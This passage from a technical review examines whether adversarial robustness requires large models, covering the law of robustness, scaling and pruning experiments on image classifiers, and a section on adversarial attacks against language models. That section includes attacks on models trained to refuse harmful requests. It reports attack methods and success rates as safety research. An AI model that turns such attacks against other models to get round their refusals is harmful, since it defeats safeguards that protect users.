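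Peter relaxes several other conditions, allowing clouds with heavier tails and data points that depend on one another as in a Markov chain. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ still holds, but requires extra conditions on the sample size. For models with $K$ outputs, one form of the bound is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee a smooth fit. Shmalo trained networks to fit 192 random labels in 24 dimensions while penalising steepness. Widening them from 24 to 384 neurons lowered the measured Lipschitz constant only from 5.52 to 4.75, although the predicted minimum $\sqrt{n/k}$ fell from 2.83 to 0.71. The penalty was a proxy for the Lipschitz constant, however, and training stopped short of the optimum. Peter also cites a result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained and the earlier weights stay random, are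 non-robust at every size by that study's measure of sensitivity.

### Effective dimension

For photographs, the number of values per image probably overstates $d$. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with an effective dimension instead, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. They prove this for data on certain positively curved surfaces.

For MNIST, they consider an effective dimension between 15 and 150, so $nd$ is between about 10⁶ and 10⁷. They compare this with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. The jump occurred at fewer parameters than predicted, but they point out that the prediction is still far closer than one parameter per image. They call the comparison "highly speculative". The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images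 with an ℓ∞ budget, while the law concerns training error and ℓ2 smoothness.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a smooth fit to ImageNet requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. They start from 1.4 × 10⁷ images of about 2 × 10⁵ values each and assume that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than the number of values per image. Robustly trained ImageNet networks had 10⁸ to 10⁹ parameters at the time, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest that good robust models might not exist yet simply because the networks are too small.

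This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give an $nd$ of 5.6 × 10⁸. Robust networks had already reached that size. However, they warn that such estimates may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

### Data without isoperimetry

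Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, require only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. A smooth function can then vary much more from one input to the next, so the factor $d$ disappears from the exponent in the first step of the proof, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/p}$. They conclude that $nd$ parameters may not be necessary in general and that moderate overparameterisation, with $p$ of order $n$, may be enough. They consider this consistent with observations that models with 10⁶ parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10.

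A weaker lower bound doesn't show that fewer parameters suffice, and the stronger bound still holds for isoperimetric data. Wu and colleagues argue that their bound is tight because Bubeck and colleagues constructed networks with a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/k}$, but $k$ is the number of neurons. In terms of the number of parameters $p$, the construction matches $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

Close to $n$ parameters can be enough if the effective dimension is low. If the images lay on a known sphere with only about $\log n$ dimensions, the model with one bump per image would need about $n\log n$ parameters. The disagreement over whether a smooth fit requires $n$ or $nd$ parameters is therefore partly about how many dimensions real images have.

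Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on how steep the fitted function must be, for models of any size. As a bounded region fills with more points, some points with conflicting noisy labels must lie closer together, and a function that fits them must be steep between them. For CIFAR-10, with $d$ = 3,072, $n^{1/d}$ is barely above 1, so the bound is of no use. If the bound held for MNIST with an effective dimension of 10, $n^{1/d}$ would be about 3.

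### From training data to new inputs

A function's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, even if new images almost never fall there. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A large Lipschitz constant therefore doesn't by itself make a model fragile on typical inputs. The Lipschitz constant of a classifier's scores is even less informative, because multiplying all the scores by 100 also multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any prediction.

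von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They prove that if a classifier fits the training data clearly better than any classifier in its family can do on new data, this distance is at most of order $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ for large $d$ and $p \geq n$. With $p$ close to $n$, that is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.018 for inputs with 3,072 values and a length of about 1. A distance that does not shrink as $d$ grows again requires about $nd$ parameters. In experiments by von Berg and colleagues on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with network width.

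The result is stated for a single isoperimetric distribution, where inputs can be far from a classifier's decision boundary on average only if the classifier gives almost all of them the same label. Mixtures of such distributions are the more useful case, as with the original law, and von Berg and colleagues note that their framework extends to mixtures.

None of this answers how robust a model will be on new images, a connection that Bubeck and Sellke left as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take a step towards it. An attacker who can move inputs by ρ changes the output of a smooth model by at most $L\rho$, so the model's error on attacked training data cannot be much higher than on the originals. On new data, no model can have an expected error below σ². A smooth model that has fitted noise must therefore do worse on attacked new data than on attacked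 training data, by at least

$$\sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\sigma^2-\tau} + L\rho\right)^2.$$

With coin-flip labels (σ² = 1), a training error of 0.25, $L$ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.64.

More and colleagues use this gap to derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. Over all smooth functions, the bound is again of order $n^{1/d}$. For functions whose error under attack is small, the bound also depends on ρ, but up to constants it is never stronger than $n^{1/d}$. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters. Such a dependence would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so it remains open how large a model must be to stay robust on new images.

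### Fitting the signal without the noise

The law applies only to models that fit noise. Suppose a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 came from two well-separated clouds, one per class, with 5% of the labels flipped at random. A linear rule with 3,072 weights could separate the clouds smoothly and agree with 95% of the training labels. The rule's error does not fall below the noise level $\sigma^2$, which is 0.19, so the law sets no minimum size for the rule. A model that also fitted the flipped labels smoothly would need about $\sigma^2 nd$ parameters, or 29 million before constants, nearly all of them just to memorise the flipped labels.

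The law therefore does not refute the fourth premise of the moderate-capacity argument, that a network of moderate size can compute the robust features. The law does not apply to a classifier that learns those features and ignores wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model, and they cite experiments in which early stopping helped. In a small example of the same effect, Nakkiran's network for black and white images lost its robustness by fitting wrong labels.

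How much this exemption matters for photographs depends on what counts as noise. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled, and a good classifier doesn't need to fit those labels. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively interpret the noise level more broadly, as the difficult part of the task, measured by the error of reasonably good ordinary models. Under that interpretation, a correctly labelled but unusual picture of a frog is also noise, and a classifier that fits it smoothly needs the extra parameters.

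The theorem doesn't support that reading, because the labels of unusual pictures may follow a rule that a compact, smooth model can represent. Bubeck and Sellke believe that versions of the law might hold without noise. They expect that proving one would require studying how learning algorithms behave as well as which functions a model can represent.

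## What happens to robustness when models are made larger

The law of robustness does not give the number of parameters that a particular task needs. Researchers can investigate this by training the same design at several sizes. In the main experiments on images, larger adversarially trained networks were more robust than smaller ones. But the gains were mostly modest, and changes to the training or the data often improved robustness as much without adding parameters.

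### Digits and small photographs

Mądry and colleagues ran the classic experiment in 2017. They started with a tiny MNIST network, which had convolutional layers with 2 and 4 filters followed by a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled all three numbers. They trained each version on ordinary images, on images altered by a single gradient step, and on images altered by PGD, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Doubling a layer's inputs and outputs roughly quadruples its weights, so four doublings increase the network from about 13,000 parameters to just over 3 million.

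According to Mądry and colleagues, their smallest networks predict the same class for every image because networks that small have to give up accuracy on ordinary images to gain any robustness. Robust accuracy jumps to about 90% after two doublings (8 filters, 16 filters and 256 units). Bubeck and Sellke place this jump at roughly 200,000 parameters.

PGD training needed a larger network than standard training did, but 200,000 parameters is still small. The smallest WideResNet that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 30 times as many.

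For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times as wide, which gives most layers about a hundred times as many weights. On both datasets, networks with more capacity had lower loss on the PGD examples used for training. But a network can fit attacked training images well and still fail on new attacked images, as the adversarially trained network of Yang and colleagues did.

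### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Two years later, Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tried much deeper networks on ImageNet, from ResNet-152, which was already deep for ordinary classification, up to 638 layers. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 out of 255, but had to make the network choose one particular wrong class, picked at random from 1,000. That is harder than causing any mistake, so these scores are not comparable with those on RobustBench. Training used 30-step PGD, and the final test used 2,000 steps.

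| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% | 68.0% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% | 69.0% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% | 68.2% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% | 69.5% |

With adversarial training, increasing depth from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points. With standard training, the same increase raised standard accuracy by only 0.5 points, and most of that gain came by 200 layers. Xie and Yuille conclude that networks deep enough for ordinary classification are still too shallow for adversarial training, because attacked images form a more complex distribution to fit.

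The last column of the table complicates this conclusion. A network can score higher under attack because it classifies more images correctly without one. Robust accuracy was 69.5% of standard accuracy for the deepest network, ResNet-638, and 68.0% for the shallowest, ResNet-152. If the ratio had stayed at 68.0%, ResNet-638 would still have reached about 45.7% robust accuracy. So about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point gain in robust accuracy go along with higher standard accuracy, and only about one point comes from losing a smaller share of images to the attack.

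The 3.5 points are still relevant to robustness. These networks trained only on attacked images, so their standard accuracy also depends on how well they handle adversarial training. The extra layers apparently helped them fit this difficult task, which improved their accuracy on ordinary and attacked images about equally.

Changes to the training recipe had effects of the same size or larger. All of the following results are for ResNet-152:

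| Change in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images | 20.9% |
| Attacked images only | 39.2% |
| The same, with fixed normalisation in the last 10 epochs | 42.2% |
| The same, with batches of 2,048 images instead of 4,096 | 43.3% |

In batch normalisation, a layer rescales each feature by its average and spread over the current batch of images. At test time, the layer uses stored averages instead. Xie and Yuille found that switching to the stored values before the end of training made the network more robust. When they also used smaller batches, ResNet-152 came within half a point of ResNet-200, although ResNet-200 might also have benefited from them.

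The 18-point jump from leaving out ordinary images does not seem to be due to limited capacity. Xie and Yuille tested whether one network could handle both kinds of image by giving ResNet-152 separate normalisation layers for ordinary and attacked images, while sharing all the convolutional filters. With the layers for ordinary images, the network had 79.3% standard accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a network trained only on ordinary images. With the layers for attacked images, it had 38.3% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% for a network trained only on attacked images.

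Nearly all the parameters of such a network are in the shared filters, so one set of filters was enough for both tasks. Poor results from a single network therefore don't necessarily mean that its filters lack capacity. However, this is not yet an accurate and robust classifier, because nobody knows at test time which set of normalisation layers to use.

The adversarially trained network's filters could also support higher standard accuracy than the network had first achieved. Retuning only the normalisation layers on ordinary images raised that accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When Xie and Yuille did the reverse, keeping filters from standard training and retuning the normalisation layers on attacked images, robust accuracy was 0%.

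### Gains that depend on a weak attack

The first finding that Mądry and colleagues list is that "capacity alone helps". With standard training, larger networks resisted single-step gradient attacks better, and the effect was larger at small budgets. But larger networks with standard training are still not robust. Even their main MNIST network, which has over 3 million parameters and 99.2% standard accuracy, scored 6.4% against a single-step attack at a budget of 0.3 after standard training.

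Ordinarily trained networks, even large ones, have essentially no robustness to strong attacks at the usual perturbation budgets. The one with zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* has roughly 37 million parameters. Fooling a larger ordinary network might still take a slightly larger perturbation than fooling a smaller one, but measuring that difference would require a strong attack at much smaller budgets.

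Xie and Yuille's results show how misleading a weak attack can be, even when the networks are adversarially trained. Against 10-step PGD, a ResNet-152 trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked images scored 56.2%, while one trained on attacked images alone scored 52.5%. With 2,000 steps, the order reversed: the first scored 20.9% and the second 39.2%. Another ResNet-152, trained on a mixture with only 5-step attacks, fell from 41.5% to 0.0%. A comparison of sizes that stopped at 10 steps could easily make the larger network look more robust when it is only harder to attack in a few steps.

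Training against a weak attack can fail in a similar way. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against single-step attacks at large budgets learned to recognise the narrow set of images that these attacks produce. The networks did badly on ordinary images and had no robustness to PGD. Extra capacity does not fix this, because the training includes no stronger attacks.

Tests with random noise, blur or other corruptions are even further from the worst case. A larger model might get steadily better at handling noise but remain completely vulnerable to an attacker, like the plain sum in Nakkiran's toy problem.

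### A scaling law for robust classifiers

Experiments that vary only a network's size can't show whether more data or longer training would have helped more for the same effort. Bartoldson and colleagues varied size and data together on CIFAR-10 to fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and training data.

They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated more, up to 100 million from each generative model. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when these match. The seven sources had FIDs from 35.54 down to 1.65. They trained 233 combinations of network and dataset against 10-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, and nearly every image appeared only once.

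For a network with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ images of perfect quality, their main formula is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48.$$

The loss $L$ combines performance on attacked and unmodified test images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the amount of data grows, and the last is the loss that remains however large either becomes. Because the exponents are small, the first two terms shrink slowly. Doubling the number of parameters reduces the first term by about 15%, and making the network ten times as large reduces it by about 42%.

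Generated images are not perfect, and the full formula adjusts the second and third terms for their quality. For the best generator, the 9.89 becomes about 7.5 and the floor rises from 0.48 to about 0.56. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts loss to robust accuracy, measured with 40 steps of PGD. (AutoAttack gives scores about 1 point lower.) Together, the formulas give the following predictions for images from the best generator:

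| Parameters | 5 million images | 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 56% | 64% |
| 316 million | 63% | 71% |

Making the network 53 times as large adds about 7 points in either column, and using 20 times as many images adds about 8 points in either row. With 100 million images, even an infinitely large network would reach only about 76%, less than 5 points above the network with 316 million parameters.

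The prediction of 64% is probably too high. On large, high-quality datasets, the smallest networks had a higher loss than the formula predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues excluded such runs when fitting it. These networks could not make full use of the additional images, which is some of the study's clearest evidence that small networks lack capacity. The result does not show whether they were unable to represent a better classifier or this kind of training failed to find one.

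The data term is also hard to interpret. Each image appears about once in training, so a network that trains on more images also trains for more steps. The formula therefore can't separate the value of new images from the value of more steps.

### Smaller networks for the same budget

A training run takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with about $6\,ND$ for an ordinary language model. Part of the difference comes from the attacks, and part from convolution, which reuses every weight at many positions in the image. In the main formula, the $N$ that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation grows as computation to the power 0.48, and the best $D$ grows as computation to the power 0.52. With 100 times as much computation, the best choice is therefore a network about 9 times as large, trained on about 11 times as many images.

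By this standard, the previous record holder on CIFAR-10 was too large. It had 267 million parameters and an AutoAttack accuracy of 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it scored 71.59%. A difference of less than a point is weak evidence about which network is better, but having 70% fewer parameters clearly did not hurt the smaller one.

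The formula also predicts that a network with half the best number of parameters needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, because it can process more images with the same amount of computation. The extra computation grows as the network shrinks further, and the formula underestimates it for very small networks.

The best model size depends on the quality of the generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the exponents directly from the lowest loss reached at each level of computation, and found that the best size grew as computation to the power 0.73 with the worst generator but only 0.56 with a much better one. Adding more poor images helps little beyond a certain number, so more of the computation should go to the network. It is therefore difficult to name a single capacity that robustness on CIFAR-10 requires, even for one architecture and training method.

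### The predicted ceiling

With perfect images and unlimited model size and data, only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. With images from the best generator, the limit is about 84%. The exact limit depends on the formula. A second formula, which treats image quality in a more complicated way, puts the floor for perfect images at 0.52, or about 87% by the same conversion.

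Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, even with an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images. This would take around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Under the main formula, this computation would train a network with a few trillion parameters. The estimate extrapolates to billions of times the computation of the largest runs behind that formula, and a better architecture or training method could change it completely. Still, it suggests that enlarging current WideResNets is not a realistic way to reach human performance.

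To find out where the ceiling comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. On average, they got about 64% of the attacked versions right, 25 points less than for the originals. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 did worse than the people, correctly classifying 44.12% of the images that fooled the network.

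Using the four sets of answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed an object of the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people had picked the same wrong class as the network. With the invalid images removed, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human score rises to 96.46%. People therefore score about 17 points higher than the network on valid images, which shows that the gap can be closed, at least against attacks designed for a network.

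The two 90% figures match, which is suggestive but may be partly a coincidence. Three colleagues are a small sample, nobody tested them on the other 7,371 images, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. Still, no amount of capacity should help with attacked images whose labels have become wrong.

### The leading models

The best network from that study, a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, leads the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench as of April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, including 300 million different generated images, and training took more than $10^{21}$ operations.

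In late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard was a WideResNet-70-16 with 267 million parameters, which scored 65.87%. The record has since risen by almost 8 points, while the leading network has grown by only 37%. The 79-million-parameter network from Bartoldson and colleagues beats the 2020 leader by more than 5 points, although it is less than a third as large. Better training data explains part of this progress.

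Networks of the same size also differed widely in robust accuracy in 2020. Among entries without extra data, the WideResNet-34-10 from Mądry and colleagues reached 44.04%, while the same architecture reached 56.17% with another training method. The best of these entries, a WideResNet-70-16 several times as large, reached 57.14%. A ResNet-18, a much smaller network, reached 43.21%, less than a point below Mądry and colleagues' network.

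These comparisons mix many differences in method, so they can't isolate the effect of size. But they show why the size of the leading networks is weak evidence of how large a robust network needs to be. Teams competing for a record use the largest network their computing budget allows, because a larger network usually does at least a little better.

On ImageNet, robust accuracy is lower even though the customary budget is smaller, at 4/255. The 30 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench average 46.69% robust and 73.12% standard accuracy. The ten most robust of them average 77.94% standard accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary model. One robust model exceeded the standard accuracy of an ordinary network with the same architecture by 0.39 points, although Bunzel took the figures for some ordinary networks from older training recipes. Robust training need not always lower standard accuracy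 compared with an ordinary network of the same design.

### What the added parameters might be doing

Larger networks could be more robust for quite different reasons. One is that a larger network may compute robust features that a smaller one cannot represent, as the argument for complex decision boundaries implies. If so, a smaller network should fail no matter how it is trained. None of the experiments above tests this, because they all train each network from random starting weights with some form of adversarial training.

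Alternatively, a small network may be able to represent a robust classifier that training rarely finds. A larger network has many more parameter settings that work, so training can find one more easily. The effects of normalisation on ResNet-152 show that adversarial training can leave much of a network's ability unused. One way to test this explanation is to train a large network, remove most of its weights and see whether the remaining small network is still robust.

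The larger network may instead fit more of the training data. In Bartoldson and colleagues' results, the largest networks benefit from extra images in a way that the smallest do not. Some of what a network fits may be robust features that appear only in rare images, but some may be peculiarities of individual images, which help only on the training images. Robust accuracy on test images measures only what carries over to new images, and it doesn't show which features produced it.

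Enlarging a network adds parameters, but it also increases the computation done on every image, in training and afterwards. Extra layers add successive steps of computation, and extra width adds features at each step. We can't tell from an experiment that deepens a ResNet from 152 to 638 layers whether the gain came from more weights to store information or more steps in which to use it.

### Language models

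Attacks on language models change the words of a prompt instead of the colours of pixels, so they have no direct equivalent of a budget of 8/255. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied whether larger language models are harder to attack. They used two model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The Pythia models share an architecture and training text, so differences between them are easier to attribute to size.

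Howe and colleagues turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review is positive. They then ran automated attacks that add text to the input without changing the correct answer. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong after the attack. This rate excludes inputs the model already got wrong, so a larger model can't look more robust just by being more accurate.

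Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, one attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time but against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging which of two answers is less harmful, but not on spam.

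Howe and colleagues then trained the models adversarially over several rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks the attack's success rate dropped from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Small models could therefore become robust too, at least against this attack.

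Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate, but more total computation, because each round required more. The formula for CIFAR-10 describes a similar trade-off, since a larger network can reach the same loss with fewer images. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not extend it. This suggests that size made the training examples more useful rather than making robustness possible.

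Size helped more when the attack differed slightly from the one used in training. When the added text appeared a little earlier in the prompt, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it appeared at the very beginning, adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size. In one comparison, however, training against a weak attack gave small models some protection against a much stronger one, while larger models gained less.

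Howe and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models that write answers, which their developer had trained to refuse harmful requests. The larger models were consistently harder to attack. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learned more from the same safety training, just as they had learned more from adversarial training. The smallest model refused only about 56% of harmful requests even without an attack, but the comparison counts only requests that a model had refused before the attack.

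The amount of computation an attacker needs is a separate measure from the success rate of an attack at a fixed strength. Success rates rose smoothly as attackers used more computation, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models. For a model of any given size, doubling the computation used for adversarial training less than doubled the computation an attacker needed to maintain a 2% success rate on spam, though it did increase it. Attacks on the same model will therefore succeed more often if both sides keep doubling their computation.

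Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. If the trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would take more compute than defending it, though none of the models that Howe and colleagues tested had reached that point. Attacking a larger model takes more compute partly because the model itself takes more compute to run. Larger Pythia models without adversarial training also took more attack steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

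## Smaller networks that stay robust

A small network might be as robust as a large one if someone could find the right weights. Researchers can look for such a network by redistributing the parameters within a design, or by training a large network and then removing most of its weights.

### Cutting the last stage of a WideResNet

A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, each a series of blocks of convolutional layers. From one stage to the next, the resolution halves and the number of filters doubles, so the last stage holds about three quarters of the weights. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied where a robust network needs its capacity. They started from WRN-34-10, which has five blocks per stage, a widening factor of 10 and about 46 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, they adversarially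 trained versions with all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage.

Parameter count predicted robustness poorly. Against 20-step PGD at 8/255, some networks with more than 80 million parameters did worse than some with 20 million. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points, depending on how their blocks were divided among the three stages. The most robust network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its stages and half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th.

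The top five of the 125 networks all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage, so the pattern does not depend on the single best network, whose score is inflated because it was chosen by test score. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it.

Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it and saved more parameters. The researchers cut that stage's widening factor from 10 to 4, then scaled the widths of all three stages up and down together.

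| Scale | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 0.5 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 1 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 1.5 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 2 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The standard WRN-34-10 scored about 52% against this attack, so a network with a tenth of its parameters was more robust. Going from 4 million to 68 million parameters added only 1.3 points.

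A narrower last stage helps less under AutoAttack. Among WideResNets with 66 to 68 million parameters, it raised robust accuracy from 49.18% to 50.03% after ordinary adversarial training, and from 51.83% to 53.46% after TRADES. Architecture mattered at least as much as size. DenseNet-121, whose layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, scored 50.34% with 7 million parameters, more than the standard WideResNet with 66 million.

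### Smoothness as an explanation

Huang and colleagues explain their results by the Lipschitz constant. They prove an upper bound on its expected value for a network with random Gaussian weights. If layer $j$ has $h_j$ units and its weights have standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the bound is

$$L \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j.$$

Suppose every layer has 100 units and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each factor is then 2, and ten layers give a bound of 1,024. With 400 units per layer, each factor is 4 and the bound is about a million. Wider and deeper networks can therefore be much steeper, which makes them easier to attack.

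This only weakly supports the explanation, because the bound allows a large network to be steep but does not require it. Common ways of setting the starting weights also make them smaller in wider layers. If the standard deviation in the example falls to 0.05 when the layers widen to 400 units, the bound returns to 1,024. Training then changes the weights, so they are no longer random. The bound is also compatible with the law of robustness, which concerns the smoothest fit in a family of models, not a typical one.

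Their measurements are more informative. They attacked test images and divided the change in the network's output by the size of the perturbation. Narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio and increased the share of images whose prediction the attack could not change. But narrowing the middle stage also lowered the ratio, without making the network more robust or more accurate. Narrowing the first stage made only that stage smoother.

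Smoothness can therefore explain only part of the result. The ratio also depends on the scale of the output scores, which does not affect the predicted class. Huang and colleagues suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

Removing that stage entirely lowered robust accuracy by about 2 points. The network with 1 million parameters was much smoother than the larger ones, but it classified fewer unmodified images correctly. Huang and colleagues still hold that adversarial training needs fairly large models, with the capacity in the right place.

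### RobustResNets

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Huang, Lu and colleagues redesigned the blocks of residual networks and adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks to see which design choices help. Their block applies the activation function before each convolution rather than after it, splits the convolutions into smaller parallel and chained ones, and adds a modified unit that reweights channels. In a network of roughly 265 million parameters, these changes together raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD from 56.78% to 60.48%.

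They also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width, and found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones. They combined the block with this rule to build a family of networks called RobustResNets. They report that a RobustResNet trained with 500,000 extra images reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 63.7% on CIFAR-10, using about half the parameters of comparable networks. Without extra images, a RobustResNet with 147 million parameters scored 61.10%, against 60.07% for a WideResNet with 267 million.

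The leading WideResNet of 2020, also trained with extra data, had scored higher than 63.7%, and a network with 147 million parameters is large. The smaller networks in the study are more relevant here. One with the new block was about as robust as the largest standard WideResNet, which had seven times as many parameters. A better design can therefore replace much of the capacity that robustness seems to require.

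### Pruning a robust network

Redesigned networks still have to be trained from scratch. In pruning, researchers train a large network, set most of its weights to zero or remove whole filters, and test what remains. This separates what a small network can represent from what training a small network can find.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, combined pruning with adversarial training as follows:

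1. Make a copy of the current weights in which only the largest filters are non-zero, up to the number that the small network may have.
2. Continue adversarial training, with a penalty on the distance between the weights and this copy.
3. Make a new copy, taking into account the differences left over from earlier rounds, so that the pull towards it gets stronger.
4. Repeat until the surplus filters are close to zero, then remove them.

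The pruned network has the same shape as an ordinary small network, so it is easy to compare with one trained from scratch. The MNIST experiments used Mądry and colleagues' network sizes and their perturbation budget of 0.3. The table gives accuracy under PGD attack, using the most robust pruned network of each size.

| Small network | Parameters | Trained from scratch | Pruned from a wider network |
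|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest | about 13,000 | 11.35% | 92.16% |
| MNIST, twice as wide | about 52,000 | 11.35% | 93.93% |
| MNIST, four times as wide | about 206,000 | 91.38% | 94.77% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/16 width | about 45,000 | 34.40% | 38.01% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 at 1/4 width | about 700,000 | 44.99% | 47.19% |

A network scores 11.35% if it labels every image in the MNIST test set a 1, because that is the share of 1s in the set. Training from scratch needed about 200,000 parameters to do better, yet pruning produced a network with 13,000 parameters that is about as robust. The jump that Mądry and colleagues saw at 200,000 parameters therefore reflects the size that training from scratch needs, not the smallest size that can represent a robust classifier.

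On CIFAR-10, pruning helps much less. A full-width ResNet-18 reached 49.31%, 11 points more than the best pruned network at 1/16 width. Larger networks therefore keep some of their advantage over pruned ones on photographs, though a better pruning method might narrow the gap.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the small MNIST networks had failed only because of unlucky starting weights. They trained the smallest network with seven initialization methods, several training methods and ten random seeds. Only two combinations ever produced a network that didn't give the same answer for every input, and both were much less accurate than the pruned network.

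They then took the small networks' starting weights from larger networks to test the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a small part that can be trained alone if it keeps its original starting weights. The smallest network failed every time. The network with about 52,000 parameters failed with weights from two of the larger networks but reached 90.19% with weights from a third. Training a small network from scratch is therefore possible but unreliable, at least at that size.

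### How much can go

*Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) gives more trustworthy figures for photographs because it tests many methods with AutoAttack. The original papers often relied on PGD, and their published scores were about 2 to 6 points higher. The table shows robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 after removing individual weights.

| Pruning method | Before pruning | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
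|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| RADMM, from Ye and colleagues | 44.42% | 43.68% | 42.56% | 37.21% |
| FlyingBird | not applicable | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

HARP lost about 4 points when it removed 90% of the weights and no more when it removed 99%, which left roughly 110,000 weights. Its standard accuracy rose from 81.30% to 83.11%.

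HARP and FlyingBird were the only methods with more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. Both choose how many weights to keep in each layer, whereas HYDRA and RADMM remove the same share from every layer. Piras and colleagues tested whether varying the share helps, using the simplest pruning rule, which removes the smallest weights. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 30.04% with equal shares and 36.98% when a formula that takes little compute set a different share for each layer. As in the WideResNets, robustness depends on where the parameters are as well as how many there are.

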